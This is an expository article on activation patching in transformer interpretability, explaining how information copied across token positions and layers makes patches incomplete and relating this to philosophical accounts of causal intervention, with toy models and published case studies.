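# Incomplete interventions on neural networks when information is copied across token positions and layers

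## Activation patching and the requirement that an intervention fully set its target

Activation patching is a method for finding out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal activity with activity recorded on another input, and measures how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behavior through the computations inside it. Researchers have used it mostly on language models, for instance to find which parts of a model supply the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

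Researchers intervene on a network's activations to test whether it uses the information in them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the older technique of probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent any word. If overwriting an activation changes the network's answer, however, the network was using something held there.

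The reverse inference, from a small effect to the conclusion that the information is unimportant, is much less safe. Suppose a researcher wants to change one piece of information (the target variable), such as which person a sentence is about. If the network holds it in two places and the researcher overwrites only one, the output may barely change even though the information matters a great deal. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, routinely hold information in several places.

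### The transformer as a grid

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to each token position. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in the much-studied GPT-2 small and many more in large models. The computation can be pictured as a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. The vector in each column is the residual stream of that position. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and every later layer takes the running total as input. A site is one token position at one layer, where a researcher can overwrite an activation.

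Each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a set of attention heads. The MLP works on one position at a time, computing something from the vector there and adding the result to the same vector. Attention is the only way information moves between positions. Each head gives weights to the positions it can attend to and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the vector at the position being updated. Millière and Buckner explain that a head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the residual stream, so the stream functions rather like addressable memory.

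Models that generate text from left to right, called decoders, also have a causal mask: a position can attend to itself and to earlier positions, never to later ones. Write h(t, ℓ) for the vector at position t after layer ℓ. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a typical decoder layer computes

m(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + Attention[h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1)]

h(t, ℓ) = m(t, ℓ) + MLP[m(t, ℓ)]

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

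A change made at position t after layer ℓ can therefore affect only higher layers, at position t and later positions. Later positions keep their original values through layer ℓ, including any information attention has already copied into them. Because layers add to the residual stream, that information tends to stay there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

### One patch, step by step

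Millière and Buckner illustrate a patch with the sentences "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". The two should have the same number of tokens, so that each site in one has a counterpart in the other. The procedure then goes like this:

1. Run the model on the France sentence and store its activations. This is the source run, and its output favors "Paris".
2. Run the model on the Germany sentence and record the output, which favors "Berlin". This is the base run.
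3. Run the Germany sentence again, but stop at a chosen site, say the country's position after layer 5, and overwrite the vector there with the one stored from the France sentence.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual from the edited state, and read off the output.

If the patched run now favors "Paris", the site held information about the country and later layers used it. Researchers usually repeat the procedure over many sites or components and plot the results as a map.

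The terms for the two runs vary from paper to paper. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) and much of the work on interchange interventions (another name for patches) use "base" and "source". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call the source run "clean" and the base run "corrupted". Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, at one point uses "source" for the run that receives the activations and "donor" for the run that supplies them, which is nearly the opposite of the usual convention. The direction of the patch also matters, because inserting normal activations into an altered run (denoising) tests something different from inserting altered activations into a normal run (noising).

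To compare sites, the researcher needs a number. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Berlin", partly because probabilities can hide components that push against the right answer. The normalized effect of a patch is then

normalized effect = (patched output − base output) / (source output − base output)

Suppose the logit difference is −4 in the base run, +4 in the source run and +2 in the patched run. The normalized effect is then 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means the patch moved it all the way to its value in the source run.

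A patch can score between 0 and 1 without carrying any information about France. With a symmetric pair like this one, a patch that only destroyed the information about the country and left the two cities equally likely would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5. The ratio can also fall below 0 or above 1. Asiaee clips it to the range from 0 to 1, which suits the statistical guarantees he wants but hides patches that overshoot or push the output the wrong way. Exploratory experiments should therefore keep the raw values.

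### What an intervention has to do

Philosophers of science worked out what a proper intervention requires long before anyone patched a transformer. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward proposed that, roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. This theory depends on which manipulations count as interventions. Woodward's definition, reproduced in Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, sets four conditions on an intervention I on X with respect to Y. A drug trial can illustrate all four. A coin toss (I) decides whether a patient takes a drug (X), and doctors then watch whether the patient recovers (Y).

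1. I causes X. The toss has to make a difference to who takes the drug. If the clinic loses the list of results and treats people as it pleases, nobody has intervened on anything.
2. I acts as a switch for all the other causes of X. Once the switch is on, X depends on I and no longer on whatever usually determines it. Patients take the drug because the coin came up heads, whatever their age, their income or their doctor's habits.
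3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. If being handed a pill cheers patients up and the good mood speeds their recovery, the toss affects recovery by a route that has nothing to do with the drug.
4. I is statistically independent of other causes of Y that act by routes bypassing X. If a kind nurse tosses again whenever a frail patient draws the drug, the treated group is healthier before the trial begins.

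The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a slightly different list, which combines the first two conditions into the requirement that I be the only cause of X. This wording shows how demanding the switch condition is. If some patients in the untreated group buy the drug at a pharmacy, the toss still influences who takes it, so I still causes X, but income and worry now cause X too. The two groups then differ less in drug use than the doctors believe, and a drug that works well will look weak.

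Eberhardt gives a similar example in *Direct Cause*. Wine drinking may be correlated with heart disease only because socioeconomic status affects both. If researchers randomly assign people to drink wine or abstain, and the people comply, status no longer affects who drinks. Eberhardt reads Woodward's definition as allowing only "surgical" interventions like this one. He adds that random assignment is practical because it cuts off all the normal causes of wine drinking, so researchers don't need to know what they are.

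As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the computer scientist Judea Pearl makes the same idea more mechanical. He describes a system by a list of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes. Intervening on X means replacing its equation with X = x and leaving the others unchanged. In a diagram of the system, this removes every arrow that points into X. The causal effect of X on Y is the difference in Y between two such settings of X against the same background. The numerator of the normalized effect is a difference of this kind, in which the base sentence supplies the background and the site takes each of two values in turn.

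Overwriting a site carries out Pearl's operation almost literally, because the researcher replaces the value the network would have computed there with a stored vector. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network with perfect precision, which they cannot do with the weather, brains or economies. At the patched site itself, a patch meets the switch condition better than any drug trial could.

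### Hard, soft and fat-handed interventions

An intervention can be useful without fully setting its target. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish hard (or structural) interventions from soft (or parametric) ones. A hard intervention alone determines the distribution of its target. If age A normally influences treatment T, a hard intervention I replaces P(T | A) with P(T | I = on), so T no longer depends on A. A soft intervention changes how the target depends on its causes without removing the dependence, so P(T | A) becomes P(T | A, I = on). For example, assigning people incomes at random would be a hard intervention, though it would be very expensive and unethical. Giving everyone in a group an extra $10,000 a year is a soft intervention, because people with better schooling or richer parents still tend to earn more.

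Soft interventions leave the causal structure intact. Eberhardt and Scheines prove that, under their assumptions, a single experiment with many simultaneous soft interventions can reveal the whole structure, while hard interventions may require several experiments. But soft interventions do not remove correlations that come from a shared cause.

Geiger and colleagues apply the distinction to neural networks. A hard intervention replaces the function that computes an activation with a constant, while a soft one replaces it with another function, which may still depend on the rest of the network. Asiaee's examples are setting a neuron to zero (hard) and replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a simple linear formula (soft). Overwriting the residual stream with a fixed vector is a hard intervention, but adding a fixed vector to it is soft because the sum still varies with the input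 sentence.

A patch can be hard at the site it overwrites but only partly change the target variable, which is what the researcher wants to set. If two positions both hold the country and the researcher overwrites one of them, later layers receive France from one position and Germany from the other. As an intervention on the country, this is more like the extra $10,000 than like random assignment, though whether it breaks Woodward's switch condition depends on what exactly the researcher meant to set. An intervention is complete if nothing downstream still depends on the value the target variable had in the base run. Patching one site also lacks the convenience Eberhardt noted. Random assignment cuts off even unknown causes, but the patch does nothing to a second site that nobody knows about.

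An intervention can also change more than its target. Baumgartner and Gebharter define a fat-handed intervention as one that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. The cheering pill is fat-handed, and so is a hand that nudges a second dial while reaching for the first. In a network, overwriting a whole residual vector replaces all the information it holds. Replacing "Mary" with "John" changes the person's gender as well as their identity, so if a later "she" turns into "he", the change in gender alone may explain it.

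Zhang and Nanda report what looks like a case of this in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once. To alter the sentence, they either swapped the second "John" for another name or added random noise to its initial vector. One attention head in the first layer normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred twice. With noise, the patching scores made this head look harmful, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. They tentatively suggest that the noise gives the layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. If so, noise meant to hide a name also disrupted the components that process names. Swapping the name did not produce this anomaly.

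When a patch reaches too little, the old value remains somewhere in the network and the measured effect tends to be too small. A fat-handed patch changes the output for reasons unrelated to the target variable, so the effect can be too large or even have the wrong sign. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely, because every extra site patched to catch the old value also brings in other content. In the extreme case, overwriting every position at the same layer makes the rest of the patched run identical to the source run. The normalized effect is then exactly 1 whatever the target variable was, so the researcher learns nothing about that variable.

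### A name that outlasts its own overwriting

In a hypothetical example, the base sentence is "Marie is a doctor. The doctor's name is" and the source sentence has "Clara" in place of "Marie". In layer 4, attention copies the name from the first position to the position of the first "doctor". A researcher unaware of this overwrites the first position after layer 10 with its activation from the source sentence. In layer 16, attention at the final position reads the name from the "doctor" position, which still holds the information that the doctor is Marie.

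| State of the patched run | Name held at the first position | Name held at "doctor" | Name held at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 | Marie | none | none |
| After layer 4 | Marie | Marie | none |
| After layer 10, with the patch | Clara | Marie | none |
| After layer 16 | Clara | Marie | Marie |

The model answers "Marie", and the normalized effect is close to 0. The patch did set its site, since the first position holds only Clara from layer 10 on. But the "doctor" column already held a copy, meaning another site that holds the target variable in a form later components can read. That copy was made in layer 4, so the later patch could not change it. This failure is called early copying. In its counterpart, re-reading, later layers refill a patched position from unpatched ones. A researcher who looked only at the normalized effect might conclude that the model doesn't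 use the name at its own token. If the same overwrite had come after layer 2, the "doctor" column would have copied Clara in layer 4, and the answer would have changed.

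## How copies arise, and which ones a patch misses

Attention creates copies because a head adds information to one position without changing the vectors it reads from. The head weights each position by how well its key matches the query from the position being updated. When a head brings a name from one token to a later one, the network then holds the name at both positions.

As Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, a language model processes a story before it reaches any question about it. It therefore helps to copy information to tokens where later attention can read it, whatever the question is. In a decoder, the causal mask also restricts where information can be combined. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so whatever combines the two has to be at "tea" or later.

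### Too late and too early

In the example of Marie and Clara, the patch at the first position failed because layer 4 had already copied the name to "doctor".

Suppose the researcher instead patches "doctor" after layer 2. No name has reached that position yet in either run, so the patch inserts a vector that doesn't contain one. Layer 4 then copies "Marie" from the first position into "doctor". This is re-reading, in which the patch comes too early and a later layer copies the old value from an unpatched position.

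Both failures depend on which layer does the copying. If attention in layer c copies the name from position s to position t, overwriting s after layer ℓ changes the copy only if ℓ < c. Overwriting t after layer ℓ lasts only if ℓ ≥ c, because otherwise layer c copies the name into t afterward.

Networks often spread the copying over several layers. Let w_k be the share of the name at t that layer k contributes, with the shares adding up to 1. The share of the old name left at t is then

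after patching s at layer ℓ: the sum of w_k over all k ≤ ℓ

after patching t at layer ℓ: the sum of w_k over all k > ℓ

If layers 4, 5 and 6 contribute 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, patching s after layer 5 leaves 0.7 of the old name at t, and patching t after layer 5 leaves 0.3. The two numbers always add up to 1, so changing the layer of a single-position patch only trades one failure for the other during the handover. Patching both positions after layer 5 leaves none of the old name at t. (The sums assume that the patch doesn't change where the heads attend, which it can.)

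### Cut sets

A graph of the network's computation shows which sites are enough to patch. It has an arrow from one site to another whenever the network computes the second directly from the first. In a decoder, the arrows run from position s at layer ℓ−1 to position t at layer ℓ for every s ≤ t. The target variable enters at the tokens that express it, and the output leaves from the final position after the last layer. A cut set is a set of sites that includes at least one site on every path from the target variable to the output. Overwriting every site in the set leaves the old value no path to the output.

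All positions at one layer form a cut set. Each layer computes its output only from the vectors of the layer below, so every path has to cross each layer somewhere. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use the same fact when they define what it means for a network to contain a model of the world. They split the network's function f into two steps:

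f = f₂ ∘ f₁

Here f₁ maps the input to an intermediate space Z, and f₂ maps Z to the output. If Z contains the vectors at all positions of one layer, f₂ depends on the input only through Z. The equation usually fails if Z contains the vector at only one position, because the upper layers also use the vectors at the other positions.

In a decoder, the patch can leave out positions before the first token where the two inputs differ, because their vectors are identical in both runs. But a single position is rarely a cut set. One attention layer can copy the variable to another position, and from there it can reach the output without passing through the first position again.

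The exceptions are at the edges of the grid. At the bottom, before any attention has run, a single position is a cut set if only one token expresses the variable. At the top, only the final position feeds the output. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses the top edge to check its patching code on Mamba-130M, a language model that passes information along the text through a running state instead of attention. After the last layer, patching the position that supplies the answer should give full recovery, and it gave exactly 1.000. Patching the same position one layer earlier was more informative, because one more layer still processed the unpatched positions. Recovery was nearly complete there too, so by that point the output took almost nothing from other positions.

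Between the network's input and output, patching a small set of sites may still be enough, because many of the connections carry nothing about the variable in question. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* compares how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary" as the giver. Patching the giver's position switches the answer in the early layers, and patching the final position switches it in the late layers. The change happens around layers 7 and 8, and the experiment found no token in between that carried the information. Overwriting a cut set guarantees that the old value cannot reach the output. A smaller patch sometimes achieves the same, but the researcher has to test whether it does in a given case.

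### Two copies and two readers

How much a missed copy matters depends on what later layers do with it, which a toy model makes easy to see. Position 1 holds a value v, either 0 or 1. Layer 2 copies v to position 2. In layer 4, position 3 reads both positions and produces the output. Call the values it finds there x₁ and x₂. Reader A outputs their average and reader B their maximum:

A = (x₁ + x₂) / 2

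B = max(x₁, x₂)

Let v be 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run. Both readers then output 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run, so the normalized effect of a patch is (patched output − 1) / (0 − 1), which equals 1 minus the patched output.

| Patch, inserting the source value | x₁ | x₂ | Effect with reader A | Effect with reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 before layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
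| Position 1 after layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Position 2 before layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 after layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both positions after layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The patch in the second row falls short because of early copying, and the one in the third row because of re-reading. The patch in the fourth row comes late enough to last, but position 1 still holds the old value and layer 4 reads it directly. The two patches with an effect of 1 both cover a cut set, which is position 1 before layer 2 and positions 1 and 2 together between layers 2 and 4. After layer 4, the cut set would be position 3.

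Each position holds all of the information, and the state of the network is the same with either reader. With reader A, a researcher who patches one position at a time gets 0.5 both times and may wrongly conclude that each position holds half of the information. With reader B, the researcher gets 0 both times and may conclude that neither position matters, although together they determine the output completely. The leak, the share of the variable's normal effect that survives while the patch is held fixed, is 0.5 for reader A and 1 for reader B.

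Reversing the direction changes the result for reader B. If v is 0 in the base run and the researcher inserts a 1 at either position, the maximum becomes 1, so each patch scores a full 1. Nanda describes the same asymmetry as a difference between "or" and "and". If a behavior needs A or B, inserting the right activation at either one restores it, but damaging only one has no effect. If it needs A and B, damaging either one destroys it, but restoring only one has no effect. For values of 0 and 1, the maximum is the "or" case, so an incomplete patch that inserts a 1 can still have a full effect. After a patch at position 1 alone, position 2 still holds the old 0, and a different reader would still use it.

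### Both failures in one trained network

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, found the same pattern in Laya, a 28-layer network that picks one of several options for a text, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. Each option has a short name and a description, and the input has a marker token before each option. Laya computes one score per marker. Because Laya is an encoder, it has no causal mask, so a marker can attend to the name that follows it.

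Khan and colleagues put names and descriptions in conflict by moving every name to the next option's description. On a sample of 320 such questions, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name and the wrong description 66.9% of the time, a behavior they call the name shortcut. They then ran the same questions with the original names and patched vectors from those runs into the runs with moved names. They measured how far each patch restored the margin between the correctly described option and its best competitor, with 1 meaning full recovery.

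The table gives their results for patches after various layers, counting from layer 0. In each cell, the first number is for questions about departments and topics, and the second for questions about hardware failures and sentiment.

| Patched tokens | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.14 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
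| Names | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Markers, names and descriptions | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Restoring the markers before layer 13 recovers less than 0.05 of the margin, because later layers copy information from the swapped names into the markers again. Restoring them from layer 16 onward recovers well over half. Restoring the names works until about the same point and then has less and less effect, because the markers already hold the copied information. A researcher who patched only the markers after layer 12, or only the names after layer 24, would have found almost no effect.

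During the handover, the two effects can add up to more than 1. After layer 16, for example, the markers restore 0.90 on the first group of questions and the names restore 0.56, so these numbers cannot be shares of the information held in each place.

Patching markers, names and descriptions together restores at least 0.86 at every layer. Part of the shortfall in the earlier layers is probably because a name can only replace another name with the same number of tokens. This held for 86% of the options, so some swapped names stayed in place. From layer 17 the joint patch restores everything, even though it leaves the question and the customer's text untouched. This is better evidence that those positions hold no important copy than finding that patching them alone restores nothing, because with a reader like B, patching a real copy alone would also restore nothing.

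Khan and colleagues then tested the route by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When they stopped the markers from attending to their own names in layers 14 to 17, the name shortcut fell from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy on questions with the original names changed little, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options made little difference. When no description token could attend to its own name in any layer, the shortcut stayed at 71.6%, so the names did not reach the markers through the descriptions.

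The copying was spread over several layers. Blocking layer 16 alone lowered the shortcut by 41.2 percentage points, the most of any single layer, while blocking layers 14 to 17 together lowered it by about 51. A classifier could identify the name from the marker's vector as early as layer 0, but the network's choice did not depend on the name at the marker until much later. Blocking the early reads changed the shortcut by at most 0.6 points.

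A copy can also stay in use while another signal outweighs it. Khan and colleagues trained a second version of Laya on examples in which names often appeared with the wrong descriptions or were replaced by letters and numbers. On the same sample, this version followed the misplaced name only 11.2% of the time. But when they blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the figure rose to 55.9%, so the markers were still taking in information from the names. Someone who patched only the names in this model could easily underestimate how much of the old route it had kept.

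It is unclear whether the same layers matter elsewhere, because every network in the study was a version of Laya, a language model wrote all the test questions, and the inputs averaged only about 100 tokens. Khan and colleagues also warn that a different way of blocking or patching might move the boundaries by a layer or two. They had expected Laya to read names in the first third of the network, but it did so in the middle. Nine of the twelve predictions they could score failed, including this one, so guessing the layer in advance seems unwise even for people who know the architecture well.

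### Punctuation as a place to keep a sentence

In Laya, the marker was an obvious place to look for copies because the network's score comes from it. In ordinary text, copies can end up at tokens that seem to mean nothing. Chauhan and Geiger (2024), in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, reported that the model collected crucial information about sentences and rules at the periods. *LLM-Microscope* provides similar evidence. Removing articles, commas and other minor tokens consistently lowered performance on two benchmarks, even when they were irrelevant to the task.

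In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained each to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then they set activations to zero at chosen tokens, one layer at a time. They considered the periods and question marks necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed when those tokens were zeroed, and sufficient if accuracy survived when all the other tokens were zeroed.

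| Model | Layers in which punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 (the first) |
| Gemma | none |

Setting activations to zero is a crude test, since later layers never receive such vectors in normal use. In layer 4 of GPT-2, for example, zeroing everything except the question mark gave high accuracy, but zeroing only the periods gave low accuracy, even though it left more tokens intact. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens "dilute" the question mark. If so, a set of sites can be sufficient when nothing else is active but insufficient in an ordinary run.

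Their patches show the timing more clearly. In one experiment they replaced the first sentence but not its period, and in another only the period. They counted how often the model then gave the answer that fitted the inserted sentence. Replacing the sentence worked well in the first layers of all three models and then lost most of its effect. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, replacing the period worked best at layer 4, where the sentence patch was losing its effect. In DeepSeek the success rate for the period rose from a little over 20% to about 60% at that layer, then fell back to 20%.

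This looks like early copying from the sentence to its period, with re-reading before layer 4. The fall afterward suggests that the information soon moved again. In GPT-2 it may have moved to the question mark, since Chauhan and colleagues saw signs of a transfer from the periods around layer 7. But they call their explanations speculative. They would have expected either a steady patching effect or a gradual loss of accuracy from zeroing if the first layers were simply moving information to the period, and they found neither.

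A list of positions likely to hold copies in one model does not carry over to another. In Gemma, replacing the first period had almost no effect, yet the first-sentence patch also lost its effect after the early layers. The information had evidently reached some other position, either instead of the period or in addition to it. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that models with short context windows rely more on this kind of summary. Window length is unlikely to be the full explanation, because DeepSeek relied on the period more than Gemma did, even though they report a window of 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma.

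The kind of sentence may also matter. In GPT-2, patching the final word of a rule of the form "if A, then B" worked in about half the cases in the first layer and in about 5% from layer 6 on. For the final word of a rule such as "All blue things are nice", the success rate never fell below about 40% in any of the three models. Chauhan and colleagues take this to mean that the models keep reading from that word. But in the last layers, hardly anything remains that could read a word in the middle of the text, so a success rate of 40% there may partly reflect questions that the unpatched model would have answered the same way.

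### Binding, and lookups that need two matching copies

When a text mentions several people and objects, the model also has to track what belongs to whom, a problem researchers call binding. Recent work suggests that language models do this with copies that serve different functions, which changes what a patch does.

Prakash and colleagues studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one character believes a container holds. The researchers propose that the model marks each character and object as the first or second of its kind, and copies these marks to two places. One copy, the address, sits at the token for the drink, and the other, the pointer, ends up at the last token of the question. Attention then finds the right drink by comparing the pointer with the address. The researchers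 call this a lookback.

Attention here checks whether two copies agree, which neither reader in the toy model does. We can add a reader C that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. Patching v at its source changes both copies in the same way, so C's output stays the same even though the patch misses no copy. Changing only one copy makes the two differ, and C's output goes from 1 to 0.

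Prakash and colleagues observed this in their model. When they swapped the marks at the character and object tokens, the answer mostly stayed the same. To show that the source mattered, they had to repeat the swap while holding the drink tokens at their original vectors, which left one copy unpatched. The model then switched to the other drink for swaps between layers 20 and 34.

A second experiment used stories that state whether one character can see what the other does. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch changed the answer on its own, but the two together did. If each place were patched only separately, the information would seem to disappear at layer 24 and reappear at the question and answer tokens after layer 31.

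Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch, in which each single patch updates either the address or the pointer and leaves the other with its old value. This is plausible, but the joint patch is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because it covers most of the text from the visibility sentence onward. It is therefore close to a cut set and would probably work under many other mechanisms too. The experiment with the fixed drink tokens is stronger evidence, because a model that averaged its copies would have responded to the plain swap.

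Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, give an example of a copy that seems unimportant until the main route is blocked. They asked models questions such as which box the medicine is in. Blocking attention from the last token to the word "medicine" in layers 11 to 16 cut accuracy from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention only to the following word, which held a copy of the information, lowered accuracy by one point. Blocking both lowered it to 8%, 29 points below the result of blocking "medicine" alone.

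Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models hold the same binding in more than one form. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model can look for the second pair in the list, for the pair that contains "pie", or for "Ann" directly, through a pointer it has already retrieved. They call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Earlier work had mostly described the positional mechanism, often using only two or three pairs. In lists of 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20% of the behavior in the middle of the list. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the positional mechanism alone.

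The forms also move at different layers. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, patches at the entity tokens affected the positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19, but the reflexive information in layers 6 to 12. A patch at those tokens after layer 15 would therefore affect the positional and lexical information but come too late to affect the reflexive information. Patching the whole vector at the last token, just before the model looks up the answer, replaces all three at once, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran most of their experiments there.

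When one token holds information about several entities, replacing its whole vector to change one entity can change the others as well. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that language models store more than one entity at a single position, including a "prior-entity" slot. The edit in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) is narrower. At the position of the word being asked about, it subtracts the average vector for questions about the first pair and adds the average for questions about the second. The aim is to change which pair the question refers to without changing the word itself or whatever the earlier tokens hold about each pair.

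## Deciding what the patch is meant to set

A patch always sets the vector it overwrites, but whether the patch is complete depends on what the researcher meant to set. In the two-position toy model, suppose the value v is 1 in the base run and the researcher overwrites position 1 with a 0 after layer 2 has copied v to position 2. Layer 4 then reads a 0 at position 1 and a 1 at position 2. The normalized effect is 0.5 with reader A, which averages the two values, and 0 with reader B, which takes the larger one. Researchers could reasonably describe this patch in four ways, and whether anything went wrong depends on the description.

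### The patch as an intervention on the information

If the researcher wants to know how much the output depends on v, the target is the information itself, wherever the network holds it. The patch then breaks Woodward's switch condition, because the base input, which normally determines v, still determines what position 2 holds. Suppose the patch inserts 0 into two base runs, one where v is 0 and one where v is 1. Reader A outputs 0 and 0.5, respectively, and reader B outputs 0 and 1. After a complete intervention, each reader's output would be the same in both runs. In the run where v is 1, the patch changes reader A's output by 0.5 and reader B's by 0, so neither change measures the full effect of v, which is 1.

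To set the information, the researcher has to overwrite both positions. The patch then reaches the output along two paths, but this does not make it fat-handed. Woodward (2022) argues in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes the lower-level state that realizes it, in a way that fits the new value. The lower-level state is not a confounder. For example, nobody can change the temperature of a gas without changing the motion of its molecules. Similarly, if the information that v is 0 consists of both positions holding a 0, nobody can set that information while position 2 stays at 1. The path through position 2 is then part of how the information affects the output, and does not bypass it.

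In a footnote to *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward suggests that an intervention on a variable with components should also change those components in a coordinated way, as a heat bath does to the molecules of a gas. He admits he can't state this condition precisely. Taking the vectors for both positions from one source run provides something like this coordination, because the two inserted copies are then consistent with each other.

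### The patch as an intervention on the vector

If the target is only the vector at position 1 after layer 2, the same patch meets all four of Woodward's conditions. The edit changes the vector, and the base input no longer determines it. The edit affects the output only through that vector, and the researcher chose the edit independently of the output's other causes. With this target, position 2 is one of those other causes, like a patient's age in a drug trial.

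The result supports only the narrower claim that, while position 2 holds a 1, changing position 1 from 1 to 0 lowers reader A's output by 0.5 and leaves reader B's output unchanged. This doesn't show that the vector is causally irrelevant, even for reader B. For causal relevance, Woodward requires only that some possible intervention make a difference, and a patch in the opposite direction does change reader B's output.

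This also explains why the effects of restoring Laya's markers and names could add up to more than 1. Each number is the effect of changing one group of vectors while the other stays as it was in the base run.

A patch can always be described as a perfect intervention on the vector it overwrote, even if it completely misses the information. The mistake is to run the experiment on the vector and then draw a conclusion about the information. In the example of Marie and Clara, overwriting the first position after layer 10 leaves the answer unchanged even though the model uses the name. Researchers should therefore specify the target before running the patch, so that the result can't influence the choice.

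### The patch as a soft intervention

The researcher could also treat the patch as a partial change to the information. Let u be the average of the values at the two positions:

u = (x₁ + x₂) / 2

Without a patch, u equals v. Inserting a 0 at position 1 makes u equal v/2, so u still depends on v, but half as strongly. This is a soft intervention in Eberhardt and Scheines' sense. Geiger and colleagues use a separate term, "interventional", for an intervention that can define a variable's new rule in terms of its old one. Halving the old value of u is an example.

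An incomplete patch can still provide causal evidence if it is read as a soft intervention. If the output changes, and the patch altered nothing else that affects the output, then the output depends on the information. Soft interventions leave correlations in place, but these matter less here than in a drug trial because the researcher can run the same base input with and without the patch.

Estimating the size of the effect is harder. Dividing the change in the output by the change in u works for reader A because its output is proportional to u. The output falls by 0.5 when u falls by 0.5, which gives the correct effect of 1. For reader B, the same calculation gives 0. If the researcher instead inserts a 1 into a base run where v is 0, reader B's output rises by 1 while u rises by 0.5, so the estimate is 2. The calculation also requires knowing how much of the information the patch changed,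 which a researcher who has missed a copy doesn't know.

Treating u as a cause raises a further problem. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward requires that all, or almost all, of the lower-level states that realize a variable's value have the same effect, which rules out ambiguous manipulations. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022) discusses a standard example, total cholesterol. In the usual story, one kind of cholesterol promotes heart disease and another protects against it, so raising the total has no definite effect. The paper points out that this ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error, because total cholesterol is the wrong variable for the study.

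A half-changed piece of information can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a reader gives position 1 a weight of 0.8 and position 2 a weight of 0.2. The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have u = 0.5, but the output is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Changing half of the information therefore has no single effect to measure.

### The copies as separate variables

The mistake may instead be treating the two copies as one variable. If x₁ and x₂ are separate variables, the patch is a complete intervention on x₁. The researcher then needs a hypothesis about both variables and the rule that combines them, but can leave position 2 unexamined when making a claim about only one vector.

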